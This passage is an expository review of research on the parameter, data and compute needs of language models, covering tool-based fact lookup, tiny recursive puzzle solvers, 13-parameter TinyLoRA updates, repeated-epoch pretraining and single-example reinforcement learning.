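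The evidence on verbatim recall fits this explanation. The researchers tested whether networks could complete a passage word for word from its beginning. Networks trained on very small datasets could do this for every training passage, given its first 32 tokens. Networks trained on large enough datasets completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so their successes came from predictable text. These results apply to passages that occur only once in the training data. Models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times, so a large model may still recite a famous poem.

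### A counting proof for facts

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare two ways to recall facts, storing them in the weights and fetching them from a database. (The version for the 2026 ICLR conference has the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.)

Their first theorem applies the count of possible weight settings to a table of facts. Suppose the table lists n people and gives each a value for several attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. If the attributes have V1, V2 and so on possible values, there are V1 × V2 × … ways to describe one person and (V1 × V2 × …)^n ways to fill in the whole table. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings. Each setting can match at most one table perfectly, so if the network is to be able to learn every possible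 table, then

2^(bP) ≥ (V1 × V2 × …)^n.

Taking logarithms gives

P ≥ (n / b) × (log2 V1 + log2 V2 + …).

The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of people. The proof does not depend on the network's design or training method.

In the paper's experiments, each person has four attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.8 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.0 |
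| Current address | 213 | 7.7 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.6 |
| Total | | 31.2 |

Storing the facts about a million people takes about 31 million bits. If a network could use all 16 bits of each parameter for facts, it would need about 2 million parameters. At the measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter, it needs about 16 million.

The theorem covers arbitrary tables, in which any combination of values is possible. Real facts often follow patterns, which reduce the number of plausible tables and hence the number of bits needed. Houliston and colleagues argue that the requirement would still grow linearly with the number of "effective facts" left after accounting for these patterns.

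### A small network that can look up any fact

The second theorem describes a transformer with at most eight layers that can answer questions about any such table if it has access to a database. Its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of people or on how many values each attribute can take.

To answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the network uses its first layer to work out the position of each token. The next two layers detect the fixed opening words and so identify the attribute as a birthplace. The fourth finds the length of the name by measuring the distance from the end of the opening words to the question mark and subtracting the length of the closing word "born?". The network can now write the first part of a database query for a birthplace. Later layers find the start of the name in the question and copy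 the name into the query one token at a time, and the last layer closes the query. When the database returns "Germany", the network copies that word into its answer in the same way.

The network does not need to have seen the name before. The same weights also work with a different database, even one that contradicts the first, whereas a network that stores facts in its weights needs different weights for each database.

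The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates and stay below a maximum length. It shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. The database must still hold all the facts, so the system's total storage grows with the number of people even though the network does not.

### When networks learn to query

Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters from scratch. They trained some to answer questions directly and others on examples in which a database query came before the answer. For each number of facts, they looked for the smallest network that could recall at least 95 percent of them.

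Networks that answered directly needed roughly 8.14 parameters per fact, plus a fixed 5,171. The average fact in the table contains 7.8 bits, so each additional parameter stored a little under one bit. This is less than Allen-Zhu and Li measured, perhaps because these networks were small and had to spell out every name and date one character at a time. With few facts, the requirement grew more slowly than this rate, and the researchers don't explain why.

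For networks with database access, the requirement also rose at first but levelled off at around 1,000 facts. Tests with unfamiliar databases suggest that, beyond this point, the variety of examples made the general lookup procedure easier to learn than the individual answers. Networks trained on more than about 1,000 facts could query new databases reliably. Those trained on fewer did worse on a new database than a program that gives the same answer to every question, so they had evidently memorised their training examples even though they could have looked the answers up.

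In another experiment, the researchers made some facts depend on a person's family name. The more often relatives shared a birthplace, address and occupation, the fewer parameters a network needed to recall the table from its weights. This saving is expected, because relatives who share attributes take fewer bits to describe. Five unrelated people take 156 bits, while five relatives who share all three attributes and differ only in their birth dates take 87.

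### Adding facts to released models

Houliston and colleagues also trained existing models further on the same kind of facts. They used six models from the SmolLM2 and Llama 3 families, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and taught them 500 to 50,000 facts. After each model reached 95 percent recall, they tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a text.

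Memorising facts lowered the HellaSwag scores, especially for small models and large numbers of facts. Even the larger models did worse after memorising more than about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database scored almost the same as before. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts the database held, while memorising took longer as the number of facts grew. Training on queries was sometimes slightly unstable, so the researchers stopped it early.

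The paper attributes the damage to both limited capacity and interference, in which changing the weights to store new facts disrupts what the model already knew. Interference is the more convincing explanation. The 50,000 facts contain about 390,000 bits, which at 2 bits per parameter is less than 0.15 percent of the smallest model's capacity and less than 0.003 percent of the largest's. Most of the damage also occurred early in training, before the models had perfected their recall. The experiment is strong evidence against this way of adding facts, but it doesn't show that the models had run out of capacity.

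### Models that keep facts outside their weights

Developers usually add a search tool to a model that has already memorised a great deal. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch to leave facts out of their weights.

Other AI models first marked the names, dates and other specific facts in the training text. The new model learned to predict the unmarked text in the usual way, but training did not reward it for predicting the marked words. Instead, it learned to write a special token wherever a fact should come next. The network's internal state at that token, a list of numbers, serves as the search query. Training made this list similar to the one the network produces for a question with that fact as its answer, and different from the lists for other questions. When the finished model writes the special token, a program finds the closest entry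 in a knowledge base and inserts its text into the context, and the model continues from there.

Feldman and colleagues compared this model, Co-LMLM, with an ordinary model with the same training text and the same number of parameters, 360 million. They also tested both with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant passages and places them before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, PopQA covers obscure people and works, and SimpleQA Verified contains deliberately difficult questions that each have one undisputed answer.

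| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 |
| Co-LMLM without its knowledge base | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 |

Without its knowledge base, Co-LMLM did worse than the ordinary model on all three, so the training had kept many facts out of the weights. Co-LMLM still matched the ordinary model on five tests of common sense and language understanding, averaging 55.1 percent against 55.0. In a smaller experiment with only Wikipedia as training text, the score fell slightly, from 41.8 to 40.6 percent.

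Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA Verified is close to the public leaderboard score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark is meant to measure what models recall from their weights, so this compares a small model using a reference library to much more capable models without one.

Co-LMLM's knowledge base has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. At 240 bytes each, the search keys alone take up some 58 GB, about 80 times as much as the model's weights at 16 bits per parameter. Separating the facts from the weights therefore doesn't save storage, but it makes the facts easy to correct or remove. In one test, the researchers deleted the entries about a group of fictional authors. The model then answered questions about those authors much like a model that had never encountered them, and its other knowledge remained intact.

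### The costs of looking things up

A model can immediately give an answer stored in its weights, but to look one up it must form a query, wait for the result and read it. Feldman and colleagues found that Co-LMLM takes about 2.2 milliseconds to form a query from its internal state, while a version that writes its queries in words takes about 28.6. Neither figure includes the search itself. Each result also takes up space in the context.

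The model also has to detect when it needs a fact and search for the right one. Co-LMLM answered 45 of 100 PopQA questions incorrectly. In 32 of these cases the search returned the wrong information, and in 12 the model never searched for the relevant fact. In only one case did the model retrieve the right answer and fail to use it.

Some of the failed searches show how much retrieval depends on the query. At least five books are titled *Rage*. When asked for the author, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but the benchmark expected Jonathan Kellerman. For a question about who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved an entry about a photography magazine. Asked who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director but not the screenwriter.

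Forcing the model to search before every answer helped only a little. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong.

Even a perfect query can return only what the knowledge base contains. When Feldman and colleagues tested Co-LMLM on general web pages, it predicted the text much worse with a knowledge base drawn only from Wikipedia than with one that also covered web pages. A model that has learned to copy what it retrieves will also repeat errors in the knowledge base, such as a wrong birth date, and may have nothing in its weights to check them against.

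## Experiments with very small networks and very small updates

A procedure, unlike a list of independent facts, can be short and still answer any number of questions, so a small network might learn a difficult skill if it has enough time to compute. Experiments with puzzles support this. In other experiments, adding 26 bytes of new parameters to a large model made it noticeably better at mathematics, though those bytes do nothing without the model.

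### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, that illustrate the rule, and must then apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

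The puzzles require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond what young children have, so they test skill largely independently of stored facts. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, have more complex rules.

### One small network, used hundreds of times

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with two layers and 7 million parameters, which fit into 14 MB at 16 bits each. It uses three sets of numbers: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratch area z for intermediate results. It revises its answer as follows.

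1. The network reads x, y and z and writes a new z. It does this six times.
2. It reads y and z, without x, and writes a new y.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 twice more.

The same two layers do both jobs, and the presence or absence of x indicates which job to do. One revision takes 21 passes through the network, so 16 revisions take 336. A conventional network with separate layers of this size for every pass would have more than two billion parameters.

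After each revision during training, a program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it currently has.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design on very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 training puzzles, 1,000 reshuffled copies of each, and 423,000 other puzzles for the test. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4 percent. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in a single pass solved none. Variants of the small network show what mattered:

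| Variant | Parameters | Layers applied per revision | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 5 million | 42 | 87.4 |
| Two layers, fewer passes | 5 million | 12 | 73.7 |
| Four layers | 10 million | 48 | 79.5 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 10 million | 42 | 82.4 |

Doubling the number of parameters made the results worse. More passes through the same parameters improved the results up to a point, but at 72 layers per revision the score slipped to 84.2 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger networks fitted the training puzzles too closely, but has no theory to explain the effect. With more training data, the larger networks might well have done better than the smaller ones.

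### The ARC scores in 2025 and now

TRM solved 44.6 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared it with the large language models of the time:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | Undisclosed | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini-high | Undisclosed | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 |
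| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 with custom software | 1.7 trillion | 79.6 | 29.4 |

TRM beat a model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, but Grok 4 was well ahead of it even then.

Large models have since nearly solved both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, where systems had to run without internet access, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 category with a score of 91.25 percent, according to the Fields Model Initiative's press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

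Networks trained from scratch on the puzzles have also improved, using about ten times as many parameters as TRM. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that also solved about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a transformer with 76 million parameters scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

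### Votes, identifiers and example pairs

When TRM answers an ARC puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, which is a list of 512 numbers adjusted during training. It does not receive the example pairs that a person would use to work out the rule, so anything it has learned about the rule is in those 512 numbers and the network's weights.

The tiny recursive model learned the rule of an evaluation puzzle because its training data included that puzzle's example pairs. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) lists the data for ARC-AGI-2 as 1,000 training puzzles, 160 from a related collection and the 120 evaluation puzzles, without the answers to the test grids. Every solver may study the example pairs, so this isn't cheating, but the network needs further training before it can attempt a new puzzle.

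Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined one released copy of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. When they replaced the identifiers with a blank or with random ones, its score fell from 40 percent to zero, as one would expect of a network that has no other way to tell which rule applies.

The identifiers also complicate the parameter count. The training program makes about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by rotating, mirroring, shifting and recolouring the grids, and each version has its own identifier. For 1,280 puzzles, the identifiers contain as many as 655 million numbers, over 90 times the advertised 7 million parameters. However, the shortest description of these numbers cannot be much longer than the training data. With about eight grids per puzzle and at most 3,000 bits per grid, the puzzles contain no more than about 31 million bits, or 4 MB.

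Part of TRM's score comes from repeated attempts. The model answers up to 1,000 altered versions of the test grid, and a program picks the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM solved 29.25 percent of the puzzles with a single attempt on the original grid, compared with 40 percent when it used the vote. Voting reuses the same weights up to 1,000 times, so it too substitutes computing time for parameters.

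Recursion raised the score of this copy of TRM less than its design suggests, from 38.25 percent after the first of its four recursion steps to 40.5 percent after the last. Repeated revision may matter more during training. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of TRM's predecessor in which training with several revisions instead of one raised the score from 19 to 39 percent.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that an identifier acts as a key that retrieves a program for its puzzle, which the small network then runs. If so, a trained network should solve new puzzles once it has suitable identifiers for them. McGovern tested this by freezing a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and training only new identifiers for ARC-AGI-2. The score was close to zero. Adjusting all the weights worked much better, so the network had not become a general interpreter for puzzle rules.

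McGovern also trained a copy of TRM that reached 10 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. After brief further training on the example pairs from unseen competition puzzles, it solved 6.67 percent of those puzzles. The winning entry in that year's competition, a larger model, scored 24 percent.

### Simpler versions

Later work showed that much of TRM's design is unnecessary for ARC. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small ordinary transformer with no recursive revision. It also has a learned identifier for each puzzle and trains on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, it matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and trains from scratch on each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1.

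*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) keeps the recursion but merges the answer and the scratch area into a single set of numbers. Each pass blends the network's new output into this set. Some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and the program reads the answer only from the slow ones. Without this blending, the network solved 99 percent of its training Sudokus but 55 percent of new ones. A network the size of TRM that used the blending reached 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

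Their Sudoku results are the clearest evidence that reusing weights can replace adding more. They trained a network with 5 million parameters to make up to 16 revisions, then changed only the number of revisions it made in the test:

| Revisions | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1 |
| 16 | 91.2 |
| 32 | 94.8 |
| 64 | 96.7 |

Going from 16 to 64 revisions eliminated more than 60 percent of the errors without changing any parameters. Extra steps probably help more on Sudoku than on ARC because all Sudokus share the same rules, so a solver that knows them can keep working out their consequences. In an ARC puzzle the hard part is finding the rule, and more steps won't help a network that has learned the wrong one.

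### What a puzzle solver shows about general ability

TRM is a good counterexample to the idea that a task must need many parameters if large models fail at it. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini all scored zero on the same Sudokus. But the rules of Sudoku fit into a paragraph, and a few dozen lines of code can solve any puzzle by trial and error. The skill has a short description, so it isn't surprising that 5 million parameters are enough for it.

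The results are much weaker evidence of how small a general system could be. TRM needs separate weights for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the best design also varies by task. The version that did best on Sudoku replaces attention with a simpler mechanism and solved none of the mazes. None of these networks can read a sentence. A general assistant needs many procedures, along with the facts and language to apply them, and the puzzle experiments don't measure how much space these take. Cognizant likewise says its result does not mean specialised models can replace large general ones across every task.

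### An update of 13 numbers

Training a small network from scratch gives an upper limit on how many parameters a whole skill needs. Another approach is to start with a large model and measure how little has to change for it to improve. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters.

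Even the smallest standard LoRA adapter for a model of about this size has some 3 million parameters. To get below that, the researchers designed a method called TinyLoRA. The model's layers contain large tables of weights, and TinyLoRA changes each table W to

W' = W + U Σ (v1 P1 + v2 P2 + …) Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard calculation that breaks W into pairs, each made up of an input pattern and the output pattern it produces, and ranks the pairs by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest. P1, P2 and so on are fixed random matrices with two rows and two columns, and each remixes the two pairs differently. Training adjusts only the numbers v1, v2 and so on, which determine how much of each remix to add. Many weight matrices in the model can share these numbers, so the total can be as low as one.

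The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model attempted each problem four times, and an attempt earned a reward only if its final answer was exactly right. Training then made the rewarded attempts more likely. Training 13 numbers raised the score on separate test problems from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes.

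The update is too small to be a list of answers. The test has 1,319 problems, so the gain of 15 percentage points is about 200 more correct answers. Even if every answer were a random two-digit number, storing 200 of them would take about 1,300 bits.

### Harder tests

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same model on 8,523 difficult competition-style problems and tested it on six sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different numbers of trained parameters.

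| Test | None | 13 | 196 | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training just 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter, and training 196 produced 87 percent. The gains varied between benchmarks. On Minerva Math, training 13 numbers hardly helped, while training 196 brought nearly the full improvement. The AIME has only 30 problems, so its increase amounts to about four more correct answers.

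The untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K here but 76 percent in the first experiment. The higher figure comes from earlier work by another group, which may have used different prompts or grading. Training 13 numbers adds less than 4 points to that higher baseline. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the form the grader required. The larger gains on MATH500 and AMC 2023 are better evidence of improved problem-solving, although their baselines come from the same earlier work.

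### Why supervised training needed larger updates

The researchers also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions word for word. The model scored only 83 percent on GSM8K with an update of 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

They hypothesize that this is because the two methods require the model to absorb different amounts of information. A written solution contains the steps that matter along with the author's phrasing and layout, and the model has to learn all of it because nothing marks which is which. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens and the model needs half a bit on average to predict each one. The solution then contains 75 bits, most of which may have nothing to do with mathematics.

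In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so their wording gives it no new information. The only useful information it receives is whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit per attempt, or four bits for the four attempts at each problem. Features of the text unrelated to success appear in both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, and their effects cancel out over many problems. Three rounds of training on GSM8K provide at most about 90,000 bits of reward, and the final update holds at most 208 bits.

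The comparison uses solutions that the model did not write. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions might need much smaller updates, and Morris and colleagues note that the results could differ in that case.

### A short description, given the model

Conditional complexity gives a precise account of the 13-parameter result. Anyone who has the original model can rebuild the improved one from the 13 numbers and a short program that applies them, so

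K(improved model | original model) ≤ 208 + c.

Here c covers the program and the seed for the random tables. The matrices U, Σ and V add nothing, because the program can compute them from the original weights. Without the original model, the limit is

K(improved model) ≤ K(original model) + 208 + c,

and the original model's file has about 1.2 × 10^11 bits. The first inequality says that the improvement is simple relative to the model. It says nothing about how large the model has to be. In the same way, a librarian can direct a reader to the right book with a short shelf number, but the number is useless without the library.

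Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. If that is right, the 13 numbers may work partly by making the model reuse its weights more, since each extra token requires another pass through the network.

### How large the original model must be

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 percent of their best performance, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. On the six tests, the version with 3 billion parameters achieved 88 percent of its possible gain with 504 trained numbers, and the 7-billion version achieved almost the same share with 196. A larger model thus seems to need a shorter description of the same skill.

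Training all 3.1 billion of the smaller model's parameters brought its average to 48.0 percent, below the 50.1 percent that the larger model reached with 13 trained numbers. This result doesn't establish a minimum model size for the skill, because a different training method or better data might have improved the smaller model further. Morris and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks, but they did not test any model that large, and all their tasks were in mathematics.

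A model's earlier training matters as well as its size. Meta's Llama 3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in design or earlier training may explain the gap, and that Qwen may have already seen problems like those in GSM8K.

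## Experiments with very little training data

Extra computation can partly make up for a shortage of text. In small experiments, simpler methods need about four to thirteen times as much data to match the best methods, though adding computation brings diminishing returns. Existing language models can also improve at mathematics by practising on a single problem, or on problems they write themselves, but they start with everything they learned from their original training data.

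### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one pass through a dataset. A second epoch adds no new information because the training program reads the same data again, so any improvement comes from the additional computation.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repetition is worth. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as a repeated dataset:

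effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original dataset in fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. The total can never exceed 16 times. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model that read 178 billion tokens once.

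The formula implies that extra passes never increase the loss, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw it rise in some long runs, such as one with 44 epochs. The network had begun to overfit, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training text that made it worse at predicting new text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the useful number of passes depends on the amount of training per parameter. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

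2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs, where the training tokens include the repeats. This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed training method, they predict the lowest loss for a network of 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, a larger network and more epochs both make the result worse. The order of the repeats matters too. Repeating one part of the data several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

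Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimate that the most a model can gain from repeated data, relative to the size of its dataset, falls as models grow. Their constants imply that, at 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition can add the equivalent of at most four more datasets for a network of 600 million parameters, but only about one and a half for one of 7 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, since their largest network had 600 million parameters.

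Qin and colleagues infer from a fitted formula that repeats lose value as the dataset grows relative to the network, but Chai and Xiong directly compare runs on repeated data with single-pass runs and find that repeats gain value. Chai and Xiong's method is more reliable because small errors in a fitted formula can greatly change the estimated value of a token.

### More computation on a fixed dataset

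Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a network could learn from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing time. They found that ordinary training overfits partly because it uses too little weight decay. With up to about 30 times the usual amount, results kept improving as networks got larger.

Ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting points and whose predictions are averaged, improved the results further. The best ensemble had five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights are about 33 times as long as the text at 17 bits per token. The text had therefore already limited the complexity of the weights, yet the additional parameters still helped.

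The final system does not always need a large ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight smaller networks generate text, then trained one network of 300 million parameters on that text and the original data. This network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network of its size.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an ensemble with less computation. They save a copy of a network after every two epochs, then temporarily increase the size of the training adjustments so that the next copy will be different. Most copies also learn from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they use a small set of additional text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions. This text provides information beyond the 100 million tokens that train the networks.

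Other methods alter the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. In another version, they inserted Llama's explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid randomly chosen input tokens so that a network could not rely on memorised passages. They also re-examined a claim that diffusion language models, which are trained to fill in hidden tokens, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. The advantage largely disappeared when both kinds of model were trained with strong weight decay.

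In the table, a gain of 2 means that the comparison method would need twice as much text to do equally well.

| Method | Different tokens | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden input tokens | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 | Network with strong weight decay |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 200 million | 1.48 | Network with strong weight decay |
| 32 inserted explanations per document | 200 million | 1.80 | Network with strong weight decay |
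| One network with strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.09 | Ordinary repeated training |
| Five such networks | 200 million | 3.75 | Ordinary repeated training |
| Unlimited number and size of networks (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.17 | Ordinary repeated training |
| Eight separate networks, 256 epochs in total | 100 million | 10 | nanochat, a simple training program |
| Saved copies, 256 epochs in total | 100 million | 12 | nanochat |
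| Saved copies, 960 epochs in total | 100 million | 12.9 | nanochat |

The experiments used different comparison methods, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other. Within each experiment, returns clearly diminished. Mandal and colleagues used almost four times as many epochs to get from 12 to 12.9. The benefit of rewriting levelled off at around 32 versions per document, though the benefit of inserting explanations showed less sign of levelling off.

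The rewriting experiments also use information from outside the small dataset. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its rewrites may contain facts and expressions that the 200 million tokens lack. The researchers argue that this doesn't fully explain the benefit, but they did not train a rewriting model on the small dataset alone.

Another approach is to train first on computer-generated sequences, which are available in unlimited amounts, and then on language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that this can help when language data are scarce and the extra computation is not counted. When total computation was the same, training on language alone did as well or better.

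Even a gain of 12.9 makes 100 million tokens worth only 1.3 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the text behind Llama 3.1 8B.

A model that has already had extensive training can get further with a small dataset. Kim and colleagues (2025) further trained a released Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model conventionally trained on 73 billion tokens. Both the ensemble and better training settings contributed to this result. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect with worked solutions to reasoning problems. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples improved an existing model more than one pass over a larger set.

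### Practising on one problem

Reinforcement learning can use even fewer examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialised in mathematics. A base model has finished its main training on text but has not had the later training that makes a model follow instructions.

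At each step, the model wrote 1,024 solutions to the same problem, and a program rewarded those whose final answer matched the recorded one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (a set of competition-style problems) and the average over six mathematics tests.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
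| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The model mastered the single problem within 100 steps but kept improving on the tests. Its average score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

The problem didn't have to be difficult, or even have an accurate answer. Another successful example asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model usually completed the earlier steps, and it answered 12.7 in 58 percent of attempts, so it had little algebra to learn from this problem.

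Much of the gain probably came from better use of what the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues report that learning to present answers in the right format accounts for a large part of the improvement, both with one problem and with the full training set. In another test, they removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its output, and its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. Training on a single problem worked for nearly every problem they tried, except those so hard that the model hardly ever received a reward.

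This experiment adds very little new information. The sail problem has fewer than 200 tokens, or under 3,400 bits at 17 bits per token, and choosing it from 1,209 problems takes about 10 more bits. The checker's verdicts add nothing, because a program can recompute them from the recorded answer. Given the base model, a few thousand bits and a training program are therefore enough to regenerate the improved model. Training still takes a lot of computation, since its 2,000 steps involve about two million attempts of up to 3,072 tokens each. The experiment also starts from a base model with 1.5 billion trained parameters.

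*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) shows that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on an artificial problem that combined several subjects produced larger gains.

### Practising without human-written problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed the last remaining training problem. One language model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. For a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model may have to predict the output for the list 3, 1, 3, find an input that produces 1, 3, or work out the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

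The Python interpreter runs the proposed programs, discards invalid tasks and checks the answers. The model earns a reward for each correct solution and for inventing tasks of suitable difficulty. If it solves a task in a quarter of its attempts, the reward for inventing that task is 0.75. Inventing a task that it always or never solves earns no reward.

This training raised the average mathematics score of one model with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 points, and the score of a version specialised in programming by 15.2 points. On mathematics and programming combined, the system scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models trained on human-selected problems. Larger programming models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

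The "zero" refers only to the practice problems. The models had already learned language, mathematics and programming from human-written text, whereas AlphaZero began with random weights. The Python interpreter is also an outside source, but it is a fixed program. Running it millions of times adds computation and reliable checking without adding further information about the world.

### Whether the ability was already there

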